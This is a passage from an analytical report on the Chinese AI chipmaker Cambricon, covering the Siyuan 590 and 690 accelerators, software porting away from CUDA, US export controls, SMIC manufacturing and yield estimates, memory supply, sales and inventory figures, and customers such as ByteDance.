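At 700 TFLOPS, the 690 would have 4.7 times the H20's FP16 peak, so it would almost certainly be faster at training and at reading prompts. It would need more than the H20's 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth to write single replies faster. Eight HBM3 stacks running as fast as the H100's five would supply about 5.4 TB/s, but slower stacks could easily supply less than 4 TB/s.

### No measured speeds for the 590

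Measurements would settle much of this, but a search of academic papers and the web found no measured throughput for the 590 on any language model. Code repositories may contain some results, and customers certainly have their own. First Shanghai writes that the 590 passed internet companies' tests in 2024 and then began shipping.

The closest thing to a public demonstration is Cambricon's guide to running DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cambricon announced support for the model on 29 September 2025, the day DeepSeek released it. The guide, *寒武纪成功适配DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp模型* (2025), uses vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, with Cambricon's vLLM-MLU add-on. It spreads the model over 32 cards in four servers but does not name the card.

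In the first test, the model completes three short prompts with at most ten tokens each. In the second, it answers a single request with up to 50 tokens. The guide includes the model's output, which is sensible, but no speeds. It also turns off a vLLM option that records a sequence of operations and launches them together, which usually makes a model faster. Both tests check only whether the software works.

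For the same model, vLLM's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* specifies eight H200, H20 or B200 GPUs. This does not mean that one of these GPUs is worth four Cambricon cards, because the number of cards needed also depends on the number format and the memory per card. The model's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB in an 8-bit format, which eight 96 GB H20s can hold, and 1,342 GB in a 16-bit format. If Cambricon used 16 bits and cards with 80 GB each, it needed at least 17 cards, and 32 is the next number that divides the model conveniently. Thirty-two of the older 48 GB MLU370 cards could also hold the 16-bit weights, so the guide does not establish that Cambricon used the 590.

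Published results for rival chips are more informative. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that a Huawei system running DeepSeek-R1 produced 1,943 tokens per second per chip with 96 replies in progress, at under 50 milliseconds per token (96 divided by 1,943 gives about 49 milliseconds). vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports 2,816 output tokens per second per GPU on Blackwell hardware, with prompts of about 2,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000. The two results can't be used to rank the chips because the models and settings differ, but a buyer could rerun either test on a 590 and compare.

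The Huawei result also shows that a well-tuned system can run far below its peak rate. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, or roughly 74 billion operations. At 1,943 tokens per second, that is 144 trillion operations per second, not counting attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. This is about 18% of the 780 BF16 TFLOPS that Tom's Hardware lists for the system's chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. For attention alone, *AMLA* reports up to 86.8% of peak on an Ascend 910.

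Cambricon describes its utilization on DeepSeek models as industry-leading, but the guide gives no percentage and does not specify whether the claim covers a whole model or selected operations. The claim therefore does little to narrow the estimates above.

### Neuware and new models

Cambricon's software platform, Neuware, includes the driver, a library of ready-made operations (CNNL), a library for communication between chips (CNCL) and a programming language, BANG. Most developers write their models in PyTorch and never use BANG, because Cambricon's PyTorch extension passes each operation to a routine already written for the chip. According to First Shanghai, the training software supported four PyTorch versions from 2.1 to 2.5 by the end of 2024. The DeepSeek guide uses 2.7.1.

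New models are harder to support when they need an operation that the library lacks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp introduced a form of sparse attention, in which the model attends to selected parts of a long text instead of all of it. Cambricon first wrote the new operations in Triton, a language that can target several makers' chips, and soon had the model running. It then wrote fused operations in BANG to make the model run faster. A fused operation does several steps in one pass, so the chip does not have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back.

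The vLLM project confirmed the support in *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in vLLM*. Since then, Cambricon has adapted Qwen3-Next, Qwen3-VL and models from the Hunyuan, LongCat and GLM families. By August 2026, Chen was listing GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax as families that ran on Cambricon's chips for inference. He said that work on training for DeepSeek, Qwen and Hunyuan was continuing, which suggests that training support is less complete.

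Cambricon also announced same-day support for both versions of DeepSeek-V4, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Machine Heart's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders* describes the optimizations in some detail but, like the earlier guide, gives no throughput figures.

This record is good evidence that Cambricon's engineers can port an important model quickly, probably with early access to it. Liao argues that same-day support mostly means the model runs, and that long-term use also depends on stability, debugging tools and coverage of every operation a customer needs. Earlier tests of the Siyuan 370 support that view, because *PowerFusion*'s compiler more than tripled the speed of models that already ran under PyTorch.

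### The cost of leaving CUDA

Most AI code runs on NVIDIA chips through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which dates from 2007. Neither Liao nor First Shanghai estimates how much money or working time it takes to move to Cambricon, and both must vary a great deal. A company that serves a popular open model through vLLM may only have to install Cambricon's version and check the output. A company with its own CUDA routines has to rewrite them in BANG or Triton, confirm that small numerical differences do not harm the model, and tune everything again for speed. If it also keeps its NVIDIA chips, it has two versions to maintain.

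The tuning is hard because fast code depends on the details of a chip. *NeutronSparse* speeds up multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros. Its developers designed it for Huawei's Ascend 910B and then adapted it to a Cambricon chip. Both chips have separate engines for vector and matrix arithmetic, so the main ideas carried over. But Cambricon's engines share on-chip memory and rely more on the compiler to divide up the work, so the team had to add memory management and scheduling specifically for that chip. Code written for an NVIDIA GPU is less suited to Cambricon's design than code written for the Ascend.

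Cambricon is trying to reduce the work of moving software to its chips. Machine Heart describes the company's coding agent, CNAgent, which writes operations and ports models automatically. If such agents work well, CUDA will protect NVIDIA's position less than it used to, though customers will still have to test the agents' code.

In September 2026 Cambricon also joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch's development, as a Platinum member. Platinum membership comes with one seat on the governing board and one on the technical advisory council, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Cambricon wants PyTorch to treat all makers' chips alike, so that a new chip needs fewer special changes. That would mainly help customers whose code stays within PyTorch, because those with their own CUDA routines would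 still have to rewrite them.

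## Who makes the chips and who buys them

Cambricon's sales depend on what foundries, memory makers and packaging firms will supply. In December 2022 a US rule cut the company off from TSMC, which had made most of Cambricon's earlier data-center chips. Cambricon's 2025 annual report does not name a foundry.

### The Entity List and TSMC

On 16 December 2022, the US government put Cambricon and ten of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, along with the Institute of Computing Technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) accuses them of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization". Anyone supplying the listed companies with goods covered by US export rules needs a license, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

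Cambricon's Entity List entry has a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the license requirement to foreign-made products that depend on particular American semiconductor technology or software, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Adds 35 Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022). Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains that the US had introduced new rules of this kind two months earlier. An ordinary listing would not have stopped TSMC, which makes its chips in Taiwan. Under footnote 4, TSMC would need a US license to make a Siyuan chip because it relies on American equipment, and it would almost certainly not get one.

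The notice does not mention TSMC, but the rule strongly suggests that TSMC stopped working for Cambricon. Companies can evade such rules, however. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) says that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in violation of export controls. It does not accuse Cambricon of doing the same.

### The evidence for SMIC

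SMIC, China's leading foundry, is the most likely replacement. TrendForce estimates that SMIC makes the Siyuan 590 on its N+2 process and says the chip reportedly entered volume production in the third quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* also says both the 590 and 690 use N+2.

Cambricon's accounts fit that timing, though they don't show who manufactured the chips. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 1.11 billion yuan, nearly as much as the 1.17 billion it made in all of 2024. Average revenue per chip or card also rose, from about 30,000 yuan in 2024 to 55,000 in 2025, which would be consistent with a more expensive chip having taken over most of the sales.

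ZOMI's 2023 slides describe the 590 as a TSMC 7-nanometer chip, but the entry was provisional, so it is weak evidence. It might also reflect an earlier plan, if Cambricon started designing the 590 for TSMC and moved it to SMIC after the listing.

Cambricon reported that one supplier received 4.2 billion yuan in 2025, or 55.34% of its purchases. A payment of that size could have gone to a foundry, a memory supplier or a trading company that buys on Cambricon's behalf. SMIC also uses American equipment, so the footnote 4 rule may cover its work for Cambricon too, which would give both companies a reason not to disclose it. SMIC is very probably the manufacturer, mainly because no other foundry that Cambricon can use is known to make 7-nanometer-class chips in large numbers.

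### What a 20% yield would mean

Bloomberg reported a yield of roughly 20% for Cambricon's largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce gives about the same figure, but for SMIC's newer N+3 and N+4 processes, and says N+2 has the highest yield of any Chinese process. Someone may have attributed the figure to the wrong process.

Both reports could also be right, because yield depends on die size. In the simple defect model used earlier for the Siyuan 370, a 20% yield on a 700 mm² die implies about 0.23 defects per square centimeter. At the same defect density, 79% of 100 mm² phone chips would work. Patel and colleagues give this difference in yield as one reason SMIC has devoted only a small part of its capacity to Huawei's large AI dies.

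Suppose that the 590 is a single 700 mm² die. This is an assumption, as Cambricon has not published the size. A standard wafer is 300 mm across, and a common approximation for the number of whole dies that fit on it is

π × 150² ÷ 700 − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 700) ≈ 76.

At a 20% yield, about 15 of those 76 dies work. Bloomberg's sources expected Cambricon to ship as many as 300,000 Siyuan 590 and 690 chips in 2026, which would take about 20,000 wafers if each chip had one die. The table shows how the number of wafers needed changes with the yield and the number of dies per chip. Its last column uses Patel and colleagues' estimate that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 at 7 nanometers and below.

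| 300,000 chips, assuming | Wafers per year | Wafers per month | Share of SMIC's estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die each, 20% yield | 20,000 | 1,670 | 2.8% |
| Two dies each, 20% yield | 40,000 | 3,330 | 5.6% |
| One die each, 50% yield | 7,900 | 660 | 1.1% |

The second row applies if the 690 is a two-die chip, as Liao describes it. Even in that case, Cambricon needs only a small share of SMIC's estimated output. A low yield makes each chip more expensive, but it would not by itself stop Cambricon from making 300,000 of them. Manufacturers can also sell some partly defective dies as slower products.

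Cambricon may struggle to get even that share because it is competing with powerful rivals. Huawei needs SMIC for both its phone processors and its Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that millions of Ascend dies would take up to 20,000 wafers a month, a third of the 2026 total. TrendForce lists Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin as other users of N+2.

Forecasts differ on how much SMIC can expand. TrendForce argued in December 2025 that limits on imported equipment and spare parts left SMIC little room to grow, and that switching to Chinese tools was making production less stable. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected capacity to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027. They also thought Huawei's own new factories would free space at SMIC for customers such as Cambricon. Cambricon's revenue has since doubled,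 which fits the more optimistic forecast better, although some of the chips may have come from wafers it already had in stock.

### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) could limit production more than wafer supply does. According to Patel and colleagues, the US announced controls in December 2024 on memory more advanced than HBM2E, which preceded HBM3. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month before the controls took effect. China had obtained a total of about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and much of that supply went to Huawei. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025.

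The Chinese memory maker CXMT was expected to produce only about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. If the 590 uses five stacks, like an 80 GB A100, and the 690 uses eight, Cambricon would need 1.95 million stacks to make 150,000 of each chip. That is almost all of CXMT's expected output, and Huawei was trying to buy the same memory. Buying even older types abroad is difficult, because the footnote 4 rule probably covers foreign memory sold to Cambricon.

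Their model's forecast of 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 was close to the 812,000 that IDC later counted, according to 巨潮WAVE (2026), in *5万GPU芯片大采购背后*. Their memory forecast for 2026 is harder to check. If most of what Cambricon sold in the first nine months of 2026 was 590s and 690s, it must have had about a million memory stacks, whether from its own inventory, CXMT or intermediaries.

Packaging is another constraint. A large AI chip sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the system. In September 2026, Wang reported in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* that Huawei, the chip designer Hygon, ByteDance and the big packaging firms were competing for scarce substrates. ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. ByteDance, a Cambricon customer, may therefore be competing with Cambricon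 for them.

### How many chips Cambricon sells

Cambricon made 127,673 chips and cards in 2025 and sold 117,436, about three times as many as in 2024. Revenue averaged about 55,000 yuan per unit. The count includes smaller chips, but they hardly affect the average, since that product line brought in only 3.4 million yuan.

Cambricon's quarterly revenue jumped to 1.77 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025 and then changed little, at 1.73 billion in the third and 1.89 billion in the fourth. Demand was reportedly far above supply, so the company appears to have been selling about as much as it could get made.

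Growth resumed in 2026. 可杨 reports revenue of 9.526 billion yuan for January to September, up 107% from a year earlier, and a net profit of 3.715 billion yuan. At the 2025 average price, that revenue would correspond to about 172,000 chips and cards.

At the October results briefing, an investor asked about a full-year revenue target of 13.5 billion yuan. Chen did not predict whether Cambricon would meet it. The target looks achievable, because Cambricon would need 3.97 billion yuan in the fourth quarter, 12.5% more than in the third, and third-quarter revenue had grown 13.5% on the second. At 55,000 yuan each, Cambricon would have to sell about 245,000 chips and cards to bring in 13.5 billion yuan.

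That is about half of the 500,000 accelerators that Bloomberg's sources expected Cambricon to deliver in 2026. For both numbers to be right, the average price would have to fall to 27,000 yuan. The 200,000 chips in Bloomberg's total that are not 590s or 690s could be cheaper models, but at the 2025 average price the other 300,000 alone would bring in 16.5 billion yuan. There is also no sign that prices have fallen that far. Li (2026), in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*, puts the gross margin for the first half of 2026 near 55%, the same as in 2025, so costs would have had to halve as well.

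There are better ways to reconcile the figures:

- Bloomberg's sources may have been counting dies. If the 690 has two, a total for dies would be well above the number of chips.
- The 500,000 may have been a production plan, with some of the chips to be sold in 2027.
- The revenue target may be deliberately low. The investor called it an assessment target, the kind that companies often tie to staff share awards, so it need not be Cambricon's own forecast.

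The simplest explanation is that Cambricon hoped for 500,000 chips and got far fewer. Revenue through September suggests about 250,000 for the year, or fewer if the 690 has raised the average price. When investors asked in October about a rumor of more than a million chips in 2027, Chen replied that the company had never discussed such a figure.

### A large and growing inventory

Cambricon's inventory rose from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.67 billion at the end of September 2026, 可杨 reports. Prepayments, mostly money paid to suppliers before delivery, rose from 745 million to 3.04 billion. Chen said the company bases its purchases on both customers' orders and demand forecasts, but did not say how much of the stock is for firm orders.

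At a 55% gross margin, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2026 cost Cambricon about 1.6 billion yuan. At that pace, the inventory would last almost two years. If Cambricon turned all of it into products and sold them at the same margin, revenue would be about 26 billion yuan, equal to about 470,000 units at the 2025 average price. So Cambricon has been buying as if it expected to sell far more than 245,000 chips a year, even if it can't yet finish or deliver that many.

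Stockpiling makes sense for a company that could lose a supplier at any time, but it is also risky. Wafers are useless without memory to go with them, and parts for the 590 will lose value once customers want the 690. Cambricon wrote off 502 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, about 4% of its inventory, mainly because raw materials it had bought as a strategic reserve were getting old.

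The annual report also lists 857,057 finished chips and cards in stock at the end of 2025, seven times the number sold that year. These can't be mostly 590s. The average unit sold in 2025 cost Cambricon about 25,000 yuan. At that cost, the stock would be worth 21 billion yuan, more than four times the value of the company's whole inventory. Most are probably small, old or heavily written-down chips.

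### The five largest customers

Cambricon depends on a few buyers. Its five largest customers accounted for 92.36% of revenue in 2023, 94.63% in 2024 and 88.66% in 2025.

| Customer in 2025 | Sales, billion yuan | Share of revenue | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.70 | 26% | New in 2025 |
| Second | 1.40 | 22% | New in 2025 |
| Third | 1.24 | 19% | Long-standing partner |
| Fourth | 0.76 | 12% | New in 2025 |
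| Fifth | 0.65 | 10% | New in 2025 |

This table is inconsistent with Jon Peddie Research's figure of roughly 80% for one client's share of revenue in the first half of 2025. Even if the largest customer made all its purchases in that half, they would come to only 59% of the half's revenue.

The 80% figure may be for 2024, when it would equal about 940 million yuan of revenue. The top five customers' combined share that year, 94.63%, is consistent with one customer of that size. It could be the third customer in the table, the only long-standing one. If so, its purchases grew by about a third while Cambricon's other sales grew much faster. This is a guess, because the 2025 report does not break down the top five's 2024 share.

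Another explanation is that the buyer purchased the chips through server makers. An internet company often buys complete servers, and the server maker buys the accelerators. Cambricon's accounts then show the server maker as the customer, even if every chip ends up in one company's data centers. If the buyer uses three server makers, its purchases are split among three customers in the accounts. One client could therefore have been the final user of 80% of the chips in the first half of 2025 without appearing as an 80% customer. Cambricon counts companies under the same control as one customer, so a buyer could not hide its share by ordering through several subsidiaries.

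### ByteDance and the other buyers

Most reports about Cambricon's customers concern ByteDance. Tom's Hardware writes that ByteDance accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders. If that were also true of 2025 revenue, ByteDance's purchases would have to be spread across at least three of the five customers in the table, because the two largest together made up only 48% of revenue. That is possible if ByteDance bought through server makers, but the claim could also refer to orders that Cambricon had not yet delivered.

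The best-known figure, the advance order for 200,000 chips, appears in the AI-generated summaries attached to two 2025 Caixin articles, *Cambricon Raises $560 Million in Fresh Capital for AI Chip Development* and *Cambricon Books Another Booming Quarter as Domestic Chip Orders Soar*. The summaries do not name the chip model. They also put Cambricon's maximum shipments for 2025 at about 80,000, well below the 117,436 it reported, although the reported total includes older and smaller products.

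At the 2025 average price, 200,000 chips would cost about 11 billion yuan, but Cambricon held only 0.6 million yuan in advance payments from customers at the end of 2025, so ByteDance had not paid a meaningful deposit by then. The order may still be real, since large buyers often pay on delivery, but it may have been closer to an estimate of how many chips ByteDance would take if Cambricon could make them.

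ByteDance denied a rumor that it had ordered 40,000 of a chip called the 580 from Cambricon for 1 billion yuan, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Denies the Rumor of Placing A 1 Billion Yuan Order*. In June 2026, a Cambricon representative dismissed notes about large supplies to internet companies as online rumor. ByteDance is probably a Cambricon customer, since several reports based on industry sources list Cambricon as one of its suppliers and neither denial rules this out.

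There is less evidence about Alibaba. Tom's Hardware says only that Alibaba is expected to buy more as it builds new data centers. Alibaba also has its own chip unit, T-Head, which ranked between Huawei and Cambricon in IDC's ranking of 2025 shipments, according to 巨潮WAVE.

Cambricon says telecom operators, financial companies and internet companies have installed its products on a large scale, but it gives no amounts. Telecom operators could be among its five largest customers. Cambricon does not treat companies as one customer just because the same state asset agency controls them, so each state-owned operator would count separately.

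State computing centers used to be major customers, as with the Zhuhai project in 2019. Cambricon still offers to build complete computing clusters, but its 2025 revenue table does not list them separately, and everything outside its main product lines brought in only 14.7 million yuan. Computing centers may still buy Siyuan cards inside other companies' servers.

### ByteDance's alternatives

ByteDance needs a great deal of computing power for services such as its chatbot Doubao, which had 368 million monthly users in May 2026, according to 巨潮WAVE. But it is spreading its chip purchases among many suppliers. The Next Web's *ByteDance is in talks to buy AI chips from China's Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) reports that in June 2026 ByteDance was in talks to buy at least 50,000 chips that year from Iluvatar, a Shanghai company. Iluvatar had shipped only 45,000 chips to all its customers in 2025. It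 would become ByteDance's third Chinese supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon. ARY News' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) also mentions talks with Baidu.

Yicai's *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips* reports that ByteDance buys training and inference chips separately, and that Huawei's Ascend chips are the ones for training on large clusters. ByteDance would use Iluvatar's chips mainly for inference, so Iluvatar could take some inference orders from Cambricon.

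NVIDIA is still a much bigger supplier. ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on NVIDIA chips in 2026 if it could buy the H200, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025, according to a summary from Interactive Brokers. The 2025 figure is 13 times Cambricon's total revenue that year. Cambricon could struggle to supply enough chips if even a small part of that budget moved to Chinese products, and it could lose some demand if NVIDIA's chips became easier to buy.

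ByteDance is also developing its own processor with help from the American chipmaker Qualcomm, but reports differ on what it is. Wency Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, describes a CPU, a server's main processor, due in early 2027. Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, calls it an AI accelerator. Chen's account is probably more reliable because it came from people who knew about the project. If it is right, ByteDance would still need accelerators from Cambricon or another supplier.
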